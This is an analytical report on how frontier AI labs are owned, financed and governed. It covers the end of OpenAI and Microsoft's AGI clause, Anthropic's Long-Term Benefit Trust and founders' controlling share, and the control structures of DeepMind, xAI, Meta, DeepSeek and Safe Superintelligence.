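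Nadella testified that the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's post-AGI technology and that the 2025 restructuring added one (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). After the restructuring, declaring AGI could no longer keep the technology from Microsoft, though it could still save OpenAI a great deal of money.

OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, though the companies' announcements don't give the percentage. That share would be $2.6 billion on OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion, and about $8 billion a year on its annualized revenue of about $40 billion by the summer of 2026. Successfully declaring AGI would have ended these payments and let OpenAI sell its API through other clouds, so its incentive to declare AGI grew with its sales.

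Microsoft had the opposite incentive, but its shares in OpenAI weakened it. If OpenAI stopped paying $8 billion a year, Microsoft's 27% stake would entitle it to about $2.2 billion of the savings, assuming they eventually reached shareholders, leaving a net loss of about $5.8 billion a year. A declaration would also have benefited Microsoft by lifting the limits on computing power for any models it built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI, although these limits were far above the size of the leading systems of the day.

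### How a panel would have had to decide

The panel's job was to verify a declaration of AGI, so it had nothing to rule on unless OpenAI made one. The companies didn't say who would sit on the panel, which was one of Siegler's complaints, and they didn't publish the definition it would apply. In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed that "the contractual definition of AGI" had not changed, but they did not print it (OpenAI, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the $100 billion test was still in force.

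If the panel had used only the 2019 definition, it would first have had to decide whether physical labor counted. Suppose a system outperforms people at 80% of computer work, measured by wages, and computer work earns 55% of all wages. If physical labor counts, the system outperforms people at only 44% of economically valuable work and is not AGI. If it doesn't count, the figure is 80% and OpenAI can stop paying. AI experts could measure the system's performance, but they would have no special authority on which kinds of work the contract's definition included.

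A profit test would have required different experts. They would have had to forecast OpenAI's prices, costs and competitors years ahead, mostly using figures from OpenAI, which wanted to pass the test.

Some cases would have been easier. GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth on the Remote Labor Index, so a panel could have decided that a model like it was not AGI under almost any reading of "most." The decision would have become difficult at some higher score, with both companies still improving their arguments and several billion dollars a year depending on the result.

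### The agreement of April 2026

The February statement came out on the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's chips, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. Under the October terms, Azure would still host the Amazon partnership's API calls to OpenAI's models, unless the calls relied on information stored from earlier requests. Amazon planned to invest far more than Microsoft ever had, but Microsoft kept control of an important way to sell OpenAI's models.

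Two months later the companies changed the terms again. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), this was at least the third revision since the start of 2025. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell everything it makes on any cloud. OpenAI (2026) announced that it will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. The size of the cap is not public. Microsoft no longer shares its revenue with OpenAI.

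OpenAI thereby got much of what it could have won from the panel, without having to prove it had reached AGI, but it gave up the chance to end the payments early. If a panel had verified AGI at the end of 2027, OpenAI would have avoided up to three years of payments. Its chief executive was calling AGI "very close" by July, so the concession looks costly unless the cap is low or he doubted that a panel would agree with him.

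Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, concluded from the new wording on payments that the clause had ended, as did Willison and Directions on Microsoft. Part of the clause could in theory have survived, because the announcement doesn't mention access to research methods, which had also depended on the panel. Brockman's September remark about the contract, which Siegler quoted, suggests that none did.

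### Why the clause ended

OpenAI arguably gave up a safeguard against commercial control of AGI in exchange for flexibility, but it did so in October 2025, not April 2026. In the October deal, Microsoft gained rights to models beyond AGI and consented to OpenAI's recapitalization. If the reports about the $100 billion threshold are accurate, the safeguard had already lost most of its force in 2023. By April 2026, the two companies were mainly settling who could sell what and how long OpenAI would pay Microsoft.

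The safeguard also restricted only Microsoft and did not stop OpenAI from selling AGI. It kept the technology under the nonprofit's control and so complemented the profit cap. OpenAI gave up both in the recapitalization. Even before that, OpenAI's board would have struggled to cut off Microsoft, because Microsoft supplied the company's computers and the board had been unable to make its dismissal of Altman last.

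Contracts often rely on vague standards that judges or arbitrators apply, so the clause might have worked even though nobody can define AGI. Both chief executives encouraged the other interpretation, that it never could have. Yet the companies kept the clause for almost seven years and designed a procedure for applying it, which they abandoned after six months without, as far as outsiders know, ever using it. A bad definition does make a ruling unpredictable, which is a reason not to let much depend on it.

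The definition of AGI was just as vague in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and had few objections. By 2025 Microsoft had invested $13 billion and built some of its main products on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI couldn't restructure without Microsoft's consent. The larger sums at stake explain the timing better than any new discovery about what AGI means.

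## Anthropic's trust and its founders' controlling share

While OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement, Anthropic was deciding who would control the company once the public could buy its stock. A group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation (PBC), which could take investors' money from the start. By 2023 they had added the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a small body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, which now has the right to elect a majority of the board, four of the seven directors. The co-founders did not receive their controlling share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote, until the listing in November 2026.

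### Why a PBC was not enough

The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may put the public benefit ahead of profit, but stockholders normally elect them. If a board gave up a lot of revenue for safety, stockholders could replace it with one that wouldn't. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety and still let investors profit. So it kept the PBC form and changed who elects the board.

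The trust holds one share of a special class, Class T, which lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. Those directors help choose and supervise the chief executive. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports, citing the prospectus, that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. Under the rules in the prospectus, the trust can stop decisions only through the directors it picks.

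The trust gained its power in stages. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who would choose a growing portion of the board and eventually a majority. Anthropic's charter, the document that sets out stockholders' rights, tied the trust's growing share of the board partly to fundraising. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the charter on the forum LessWrong, records a milestone that depended on the company having raised $6 billion in total, and Anthropic had raised more than twice that by November 2024. Fundraising therefore helped the trust gain more say over the board, whereas it usually gives a startup's investors more say.

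*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026. Jay Kreps gave up one of those seats in May, and the trust had not replaced him when Anthropic filed its prospectus in late October. For about five months, the trust's choices therefore made up half of a six-member board instead of the majority it was entitled to. The charter in force at the time let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

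The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. One of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic listed. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026. The newest trustee is the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, appointed in October. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported his appointment alongside a warning that the listing would put more pressure on the company's governance.

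Turnover among trustees has been high. Half of those in office at the listing had served less than six months. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, had already left.

### Five classes of stock

The October prospectus divides Anthropic's stock into five classes. Only Class A was for sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits? | What it guards against |
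|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other stockholders | One per share, together at most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes | Nothing; it raises money |
| N | Mainly strategic investors such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes, the same as Class A | Suppliers gaining votes by investing |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No | Stockholders choosing a board that cares only about returns |
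| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No | Outside investors winning those three seats or other stockholder votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No | Some changes to the company's protections without the staff's agreement |

Some very large owners hold Class N stock, which has no vote. Zinner reports that after the public and private sales, Amazon held 14.6% of the outstanding stock and Google 13.4%, not counting the banks' extra shares. The company's Public Benefit Fund also received Class N stock. Lichtenberg puts the fund's holding at 846.8 million shares, roughly a twentieth of the company. Those shares were worth about $70 billion at the IPO price.

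The F share gives the founders far more votes than their equity would. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the general vote. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute their share of the vote either.

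A majority of the members of the founders' company, Founder LLC, decides how it casts the vote. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that any four of the seven founders can therefore control the vote. Fewer are needed as founders leave, so if three remained, two could decide. If the founders can't reach a majority, the F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Seven people voting yes or no can't tie, so this should happen only when someone abstains or the group has shrunk to an even number.

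The F share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have been members of the LLC for 90 days. The seven founders are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Jared Kaplan, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that each can name a confidential, ranked list of successors. If successors count toward the minimum of three, the share could outlast the founders' careers. Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since it began, and the company still calls him a co-founder, but he has no part in the vote.

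Once the F share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, explains that companies once commonly used such staggered terms to fend off hostile takeovers. Most large US companies have since switched to electing every director annually, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders.

### A change made for the public sale

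The founders had no extra votes while Anthropic was private. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing such votes to protect them from outside shareholders' pressure. The following month Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the special class, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. (Palantir is a software company whose founders also have special voting shares.)

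With the change, investors lost the right to elect their own director. Just before the listing, common stockholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of voting preferred stock elected one, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. All three seats are now filled by general vote, so the founders can choose who holds them.

The need for capital helps explain this change, but it had the opposite effect at OpenAI, where investors made much of their funding conditional on a structure they preferred. Anthropic's founders took more control because they were about to sell shares to investors they didn't know, and those investors bought the shares anyway.

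### If shareholders want less spent on safety

The founders' F share carries 50.1% of the vote at Anthropic, and they can add the votes of their own Class A shares. They could therefore defeat a proposal by public shareholders to cut the company's spending on safety, even if every other Class A share supported it. Anthropic warned buyers in the prospectus that they generally couldn't affect a vote or the election of directors "regardless of how they vote."

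Public shareholders could win only if the founders were deadlocked. Suppose six founders remained and split three to three, while 60% of Class A votes favored the cut. The F share's votes would then also divide 60 to 40, and the proposal would pass with 60% of all votes. But most shareholder proposals at US companies are only advisory, and a board with four directors chosen by the trust could ignore this one. A lawsuit would be unlikely to help either, since a PBC's directors may weigh the public benefit against profit.

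Shareholders' remaining option is to sell. Selling takes no cash from Anthropic, but if it lowers the share price, the next stock sale raises less and employees' shares are worth less. Suppliers that invested have contractual rights that let them apply pressure more directly, such as Google's right to defer money if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets. Zinner notes that having such rights doesn't mean a supplier has used them to apply pressure. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would still hold after a missed revenue target. The voting rules don't settle that, because everyone who controls the board also needs the company to be able to pay its bills.

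### If the trust wants a new chief executive

The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly. The board would have to do it, which takes four votes on a full board. The three directors in founder-controlled seats would probably vote against it, since two of them are Amodei and his sister, so all four of the trust's directors would have to vote in favor.

If one of them refused, the trust could try to replace that director. It can do so on its own authority for three of its seats. The fourth belongs to what the prospectus calls a "designated" director. Ifeng's *Anthropic Nears Its IPO* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, says that the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for this seat. The committee can also refuse to approve the director's removal, unless the trust alleges misconduct. If it refuses either, the company's employees vote on the decision.

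So the trust can remove the chief executive if its four directors agree with it, or if the only ones who disagree hold the three unrestricted seats. If the designated director disagrees, the committee and the employees can keep that director in place and save the chief executive's job. An empty seat also favors him, because a board of six, as in October, could split three to three and leave him in office.

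Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic who is its president and chairs its board, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Amodei can serve because the exchange exempts a "controlled company", one where a single holder or group has most of the power to elect directors. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

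Winning the board vote might not be enough, because the founders could use their share to keep a dismissed chief executive on the board. Employees could also threaten to leave, as most of OpenAI's did in 2023. Anthropic's rules give the staff a formal say on one board seat, so they might become involved in a dispute before a dismissal rather than after it. Still, employees are not neutral, because many have a financial stake that the trustees lack. Class E stock has no financial value, but these employees own or expect to receive other shares, which could fall sharply in a fight over the chief executive.

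### If founders and employees want to overrule the trust

A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders has always been able to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the company's description of these "failsafe" provisions. AI Lab Watch, a critic that had earlier asked whether the trust might be powerless, found the voting thresholds in the charter but said that its concerns remained.

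By September 2026, the charter no longer contained a way to override the trustees. Under section IV(D)4(b), the T share could become ordinary stock only if the trust consented and supermajorities of several other classes approved. The analyst loops concluded that any remaining override must be in the trust's own agreement. As of early October, Anthropic had published neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement that might restrict the trust's choice of directors. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how secure the trust was, even though Anthropic presented its security as one of the main reasons for public confidence.

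The rules changed again with the listing. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. One way they could do this is through the approval rule for the designated director. If the committee rejects the trust's candidate and the employees vote the same way, the trust has to find someone they will accept. The trust has four of the seven seats, so it would lose its majority if it lost any of them.

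That is a veto over the deciding seat, without the right to fill it. The founders would also need help, because Daniela Amodei is only one member of the committee and the employees might side with the trust. The F share's 50.1% doesn't settle the matter, since it doesn't count in elections for the trust's four seats. In a dispute over the designated seat, the trust therefore prevails unless the founders and employees act together.

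Abolishing the trust or rewriting its powers would be harder. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties. The founders' 50.1% would therefore not be enough by itself. Employees vote on specified protections through their Class E stock, and those votes can protect the trust from the founders as well as help the founders oppose it.

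Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the T share disappears or passes to someone with no commitment to the mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Anthropic says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." That is a sensible aim for a company whose technology is changing quickly, but it also means the trust's control of the board may not be permanent.

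### Protection for the mission or for the founders

Anthropic defends the F share by saying that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." A company that expects some of its choices to reduce revenue has good reason to protect the people who make them from investors who want quick returns. The trust protects them only partly, because its majority is so narrow. Without the F share, investors could elect three directors and control the board by winning over just one of the trust's four directors. They could also approve a sale of the company in a stockholder vote. Anthropic has long worried about powerful AI reaching authoritarian governments or other dangerous actors, and a takeover is one way that could happen.

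Some evidence suggests that investors don't suffer under such arrangements. Lichtenberg also cites Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The companies whose founders can insist on extra votes are often the ones investors most want to own, so the votes may not have caused the better returns. The comparison also measures investors' returns, while the argument for Anthropic's structure is about restraint.

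Critics argue that the trust already kept shareholders from electing a majority of the board, so the F share mainly strengthens the founders, who ran the company day to day and now also choose three of the directors who supervise them. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely, with the trust taking over only once enough of them have left. Trustees must renew their positions every year, while founders have no fixed term in the LLC. Wise objects that public shareholders have to trust the founders' stewardship because they can't vote to end it.

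The trust's independence is also open to question. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees have chosen one another since. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or make people doubt the trustees' independence. He called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' careers support his view. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants on the trust, but none of the four trustees in office at the listing is known mainly for AI safety work.

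The critics are more convincing about the near future. The F share protects Anthropic against outside investors, but it has no counterpart that protects the company against the founders' own mistakes. The trust is the main check on those, and it went five months without the board majority it was entitled to. The vacancy doesn't prove that the trustees are passive, since finding a director without conflicts of interest takes time, but it makes the trustees look less ready to confront the founders at short notice.

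A confrontation would most likely be over releasing a valuable but possibly dangerous model. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the October filing were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold board seats that the trust fills. Sharma reads the prospectus as showing who can pause a release, but Frazier said he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on that decision. If management released the model anyway, the trust's directors could dismiss the chief executive, but only after the release.

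## Labs owned by larger companies or controlled by one founder

Anthropic's founders secured their control just before the public could buy shares. At several other labs, one company or one person was already in charge when AI became expensive. DeepMind and xAI still changed, though labs like these should have had little reason to if the need for capital drives changes in ownership. DeepMind lost most of the independence it had bargained for, and xAI changed its legal status, went through two mergers and reached the stock market in just over two years. Meta's lab did fit the expectation.

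### DeepMind's bargain with Google

DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million. 9to5Google notes that it could have stayed independent, but Google could supply computing power and cash. The founders were already acting on the argument, which OpenAI made publicly five years later, that pursuing AGI takes a great deal of capital. In return for giving up ownership, they asked for limits on what Google could do.

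In the year before the sale, Google and DeepMind signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It barred Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created." The agreement resembled OpenAI's later AGI clause with Microsoft, except that Google owned DeepMind outright.

The public learned of the ethics board only through a leak. Three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to say who was on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever met, according to a Guardian article republished by the Oxford Martin School.

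DeepMind's managers also spent years negotiating for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reported that they proposed a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. They reasoned that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in April 2021. According to The Verge Today, it told DeepMind that the nonprofit idea didn't make sense given how much money Google had put in.

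Fudzilla (2021) reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told staff that a board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review the lab's work. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder, sat on the board, but he had moved to Google by then. It isn't publicly known whether this was the board described in the 2014 agreement, or whether that agreement is still in force. If Google's executives inherited the powers of the board in that agreement, Google now has the control over AGI that DeepMind's founders tried to keep from it.

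In April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. Competition with OpenAI explains the merger better than a need for capital does, since Google was already paying for both teams. Compute probably also played a part, because two teams that each train large models need twice as many chips as one.

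The need for capital explains the 2014 sale well and the 2021 refusal fairly well, but its effect changed after the sale. Before the sale, the founders had bargaining power because they could go to another buyer. Afterward, Google owned the company, and their only leverage was that staff might leave.

### xAI's route to the stock market

Musk's lab began as X.AI Corp., formed in Nevada on March 9, 2023, according to the *Filing History* (2023) from SilverFlume, the state's business portal. It was a benefit corporation whose stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder explains that Nevada law required a yearly assessment by an outsider and a public report.

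xAI gave up that status in May 2024, according to state records cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Three months earlier, Musk had sued OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. The need for capital is a poor explanation here. Benefit status doesn't limit investors' returns, xAI was already planning to raise at least $1 billion while it had the status, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since raised far more as public benefit corporations. Dropping it did free xAI from the assessment, the report and the duty to consider anyone besides its shareholders, which is reason enough for an owner who dislikes such obligations.

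On March 28, 2025, xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in an all-stock deal. Musk said the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting its debts. It gave xAI a stream of posts to train on and a large audience for its chatbot, Grok, but little new cash.

Money was a much bigger factor in the next merger. When SpaceX absorbed xAI on February 2, 2026, the lab's parent company had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, and much of that revenue came from Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). The merged company was valued at $1.25 trillion, as Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing* reports, and xAI made up about a fifth of that. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each merger, so no independent buyer tested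 these prices.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its prospectus, restates earlier years as if the companies had always been combined. The restated figures show how AI affected SpaceX's need for money.

| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 4.5 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Capital spending on rockets and satellites | 4.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
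| Capital spending on AI | 0.5 | 5.6 | 12.7 | 7.7 |

In 2023 and 2024, SpaceX's cash from operations covered all its capital spending on rockets and satellites. In 2025 it fell $1.2 billion short, about what the AI business lost that year before depreciation and some other items. SpaceX could therefore have roughly funded itself without the AI business. Instead, it needed about $14 billion in outside funding in 2025 and another $9 billion in the first three months of 2026.

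SpaceX told investors that AI was "rapidly converging toward AGI" and that AGI would be worth little without enough cheap computing power to run huge numbers of copies of it. It put AI computing infrastructure first among its planned uses for the money from its listing. The shares began trading on June 12, 2026, and the sale closed three days later, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The initial sale raised $75 billion, a record that Anthropic later broke. Including the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, SpaceX sold 638.9 million shares at $135 each, for about $86 billion before fees.

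Investors who bought shares in SpaceX's listing got just under 5% of the company's stock and about 1% of its votes. They bought Class A shares, which have one vote each. Class B shares have ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. After the listing, Musk held about 82% of all the votes and more than 90% of the Class B votes. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, as Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows* points out, so removing him would require his own votes.

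About a fifth of all the votes belong to shares that Musk can already vote but has not yet earned. He will earn 1 billion of them only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a Mars colony of at least a million people. Another 302 million depend on market value and on data centers beyond Earth. Without these shares, he would still have more than three quarters of the remaining votes.

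Before the listing, a group of investment officials objected that the arrangement violated the principle of "one share, one vote". Fortune (2026) agreed that ordinary shareholders would bear most of the financial risk and have no real say. Shareholders will also find it harder to sue. According to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*, the bylaws of SpaceX, a Texas corporation, send shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court or to arbitration and bar class actions. A class action combines many small claims that would each cost too much to pursue alone.

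The cost of AI convincingly explains why SpaceX sold so much stock, but Musk's own wishes explain the voting rules. A company short of cash would normally offer investors more rights, not fewer. Musk had complained that he didn't have enough say at Tesla, his electric car company, as Semafor recalled when the prospectus came out.

### Meta's advertising money

Mark Zuckerberg has controlled Meta throughout the AI boom. When the company, then called Facebook, went public in 2012, it already had a class of shares with ten votes each. Zuckerberg holds most of them, which gives him roughly 60% of the votes with less than 15% of the stock. He can decide how much Meta spends on superintelligence without the support of other shareholders, who can sell their stock if they disagree but cannot outvote him.

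Meta has nevertheless turned to outside money. In October 2025 it sold $30 billion of bonds and set up a $27 billion venture to build its Hyperion data center in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture. Neither the bonds nor the stake in the venture comes with a vote on who runs Meta. A lab like OpenAI, which was losing money, couldn't have borrowed on that scale so easily, so it might have to bring in new owners to pay for compute.

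### DeepSeek takes outside money

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also started High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and for three years the fund's profits paid for the lab. The fund could afford this partly because DeepSeek trained its models cheaply. Liang had no customers or outside shareholders to satisfy, so he could pursue AGI as he liked and give the models away.

This changed in June 2026, when DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). Liang put in a controlling share of the money himself, and the largest other backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). In May, he had repeatedly told investors that his aim was still AGI (Jiang,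 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

A second round followed within months. TMTPost's *DeepSeek's 100-Billion-Yuan Funding Revealed*, citing foreign press reports from October 30, puts it at 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. Technology companies supplied 42% of the money, state-owned investors 27% and venture capital 26.5%. If the valuation includes the new money, the round's investors own about 17% of DeepSeek, and the state-owned ones less than 5%. That is too little to outvote Liang, though the Chinese government can influence a company without owning shares in it.

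Some of DeepSeek's investors bought shares through a partnership set up for the round. Registration records list Tencent, CATL, China Mobile and China Telecom among its members, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The managing partner of such a partnership usually votes the shares for everyone, so who holds that role matters more than who contributed the most money.

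DeepSeek supports the argument from capital better than any other lab here. Its founder avoided outside investors for three years, then raised about $23 billion in two rounds, including his own contribution. But he kept control because he was rich enough to lead the first round and the lab was attractive enough to set terms.

### Safe Superintelligence scales up

Ilya Sutskever, who helped lead the attempt to remove Altman in 2023, left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. The company has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It has never had revenue, and its website has described no plan to sell anything soon. Investors gave it $1 billion within three months, at a $5 billion valuation, and by mid-2026 it had raised about $7 billion, according to iFeng's *Ilya Wins a Heavy Bet from Jensen Huang* (2026). On LinkedIn, 33 people listed it as their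 employer.

Nvidia also invested in SSI in July 2026. NVIDIA (2026) did not disclose the amount, but eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) puts it at $5 billion. According to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026), SSI said it would use the deal to increase its compute tenfold within a year because its research was now "worth scaling". In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a product might be close, but there was no sign of a release by early December.

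SSI shows that a lab can raise billions on its founder's reputation alone, at least while it remains small. Nvidia had seen some of SSI's secret research, but as a strategic investor it also had chips to sell. The tenfold increase won't be enough for SSI to match the frontier labs. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $5 billion would build about 0.13 gigawatts of data center, or 7% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If the research scales, SSI will need much more money, and investors may then ask for products.

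### Comparing the five

| Lab | Source of capital | Who can replace the leadership | Formal duty to the public | What changed as costs rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's profits, mostly from advertising | Google's management | None published; the fate of the 2014 agreement is unknown | Google refused it independence and merged it with Google Brain |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | Investors and lenders, then SpaceX and its shareholders | Musk, whom only Class B holders can remove | Benefit corporation until May 2024, none since | Mergers with X and SpaceX, then a public listing |
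| Meta's lab | Advertising profits and some debt | Zuckerberg | None | More borrowing, same control |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer's profits, then Liang and outside investors | Liang | None known | First outside shareholders |
| Safe Superintelligence | Venture capital, then Nvidia as well | Not public | None known, apart from its stated goal | A chip supplier became an investor |

The need for capital is a good explanation of when outsiders got a stake in these labs. Within the same two months of 2026, DeepSeek accepted investors, SSI brought in Nvidia, and SpaceX sold stock to the public. Each wanted much more compute at the time. Meta, which had the most money of its own, kept the same owners.

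DeepSeek may also have sought outside funding to help it hire and keep staff. When a private lab sells shares to outsiders, the sale sets a price for the stock it offers employees, which helps it compete for them with Meta and other rich rivals. SSI lost its co-founder and first chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta in 2025. But a lab doesn't need to raise $15.8 billion to set a share price, so hiring can better explain why DeepSeek wanted a funding round than why the second one was so large.

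Tax savings are a weaker explanation for the SpaceX merger. A profitable company can sometimes use another's losses to reduce its tax bill, and SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses made about $3.8 billion in 2025 before interest and tax. At the federal rate of 21%, eliminating all tax on that profit would save about $0.8 billion a year, a sixteenth of what SpaceX spent on AI data centers and equipment.

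Founders hold nearly half of the votes or more at Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, four of the five companies behind the frontier labs. OpenAI is the exception. The cost of AI doesn't explain who controls the labs. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have had shares with ten votes each since Google's listing in 2004, long before AI was expensive, and Mark Zuckerberg's votes at Meta also predate the boom. Founder control may contribute to the spending, because a founder whom shareholders can't remove can bet tens of billions of dollars on a distant goal. But such spending doesn't require founder control, since OpenAI has made some of the largest commitments without it.

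OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the most from outsiders, and they are the two frontier labs that still have a formal public mission and a body outside the ordinary shareholders to protect it. This contradicts the argument from capital, which also predicts that the labs most dependent on investors should have the weakest public duties. xAI dropped its public duty, though no investor is known to have asked it to, and DeepMind failed to win independence from an owner that already had the money. The law helped preserve OpenAI's mission because OpenAI began as a charity, while Anthropic's founders chose to create their trust. A parent company or controlling founder who doesn't want such a duty can do without it.

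## Whether the need for capital changes what labs do about safety

A company can stop acting on its public mission without changing it, so what OpenAI and Anthropic did when safety conflicted with revenue is better evidence than their stated missions. Such conflicts arose several times in 2026.

### What a delay costs a lab

A lab with compute commitments has to pay for them out of revenue, and it keeps that revenue by releasing models at least as good as its rivals'. If it delays a finished model for more safety testing, it loses sales but still owes the same amount for compute.

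Computing commitments increase the profit a lab loses when sales fall. Anthropic spent about 60 cents on inference for every dollar of revenue in 2025. If it could have canceled computing whenever sales fell, each lost dollar of sales would have reduced its profit by only 40 cents. A lab that has to pay for the computing anyway loses the whole dollar, minus whatever the idle chips are worth to its researchers.

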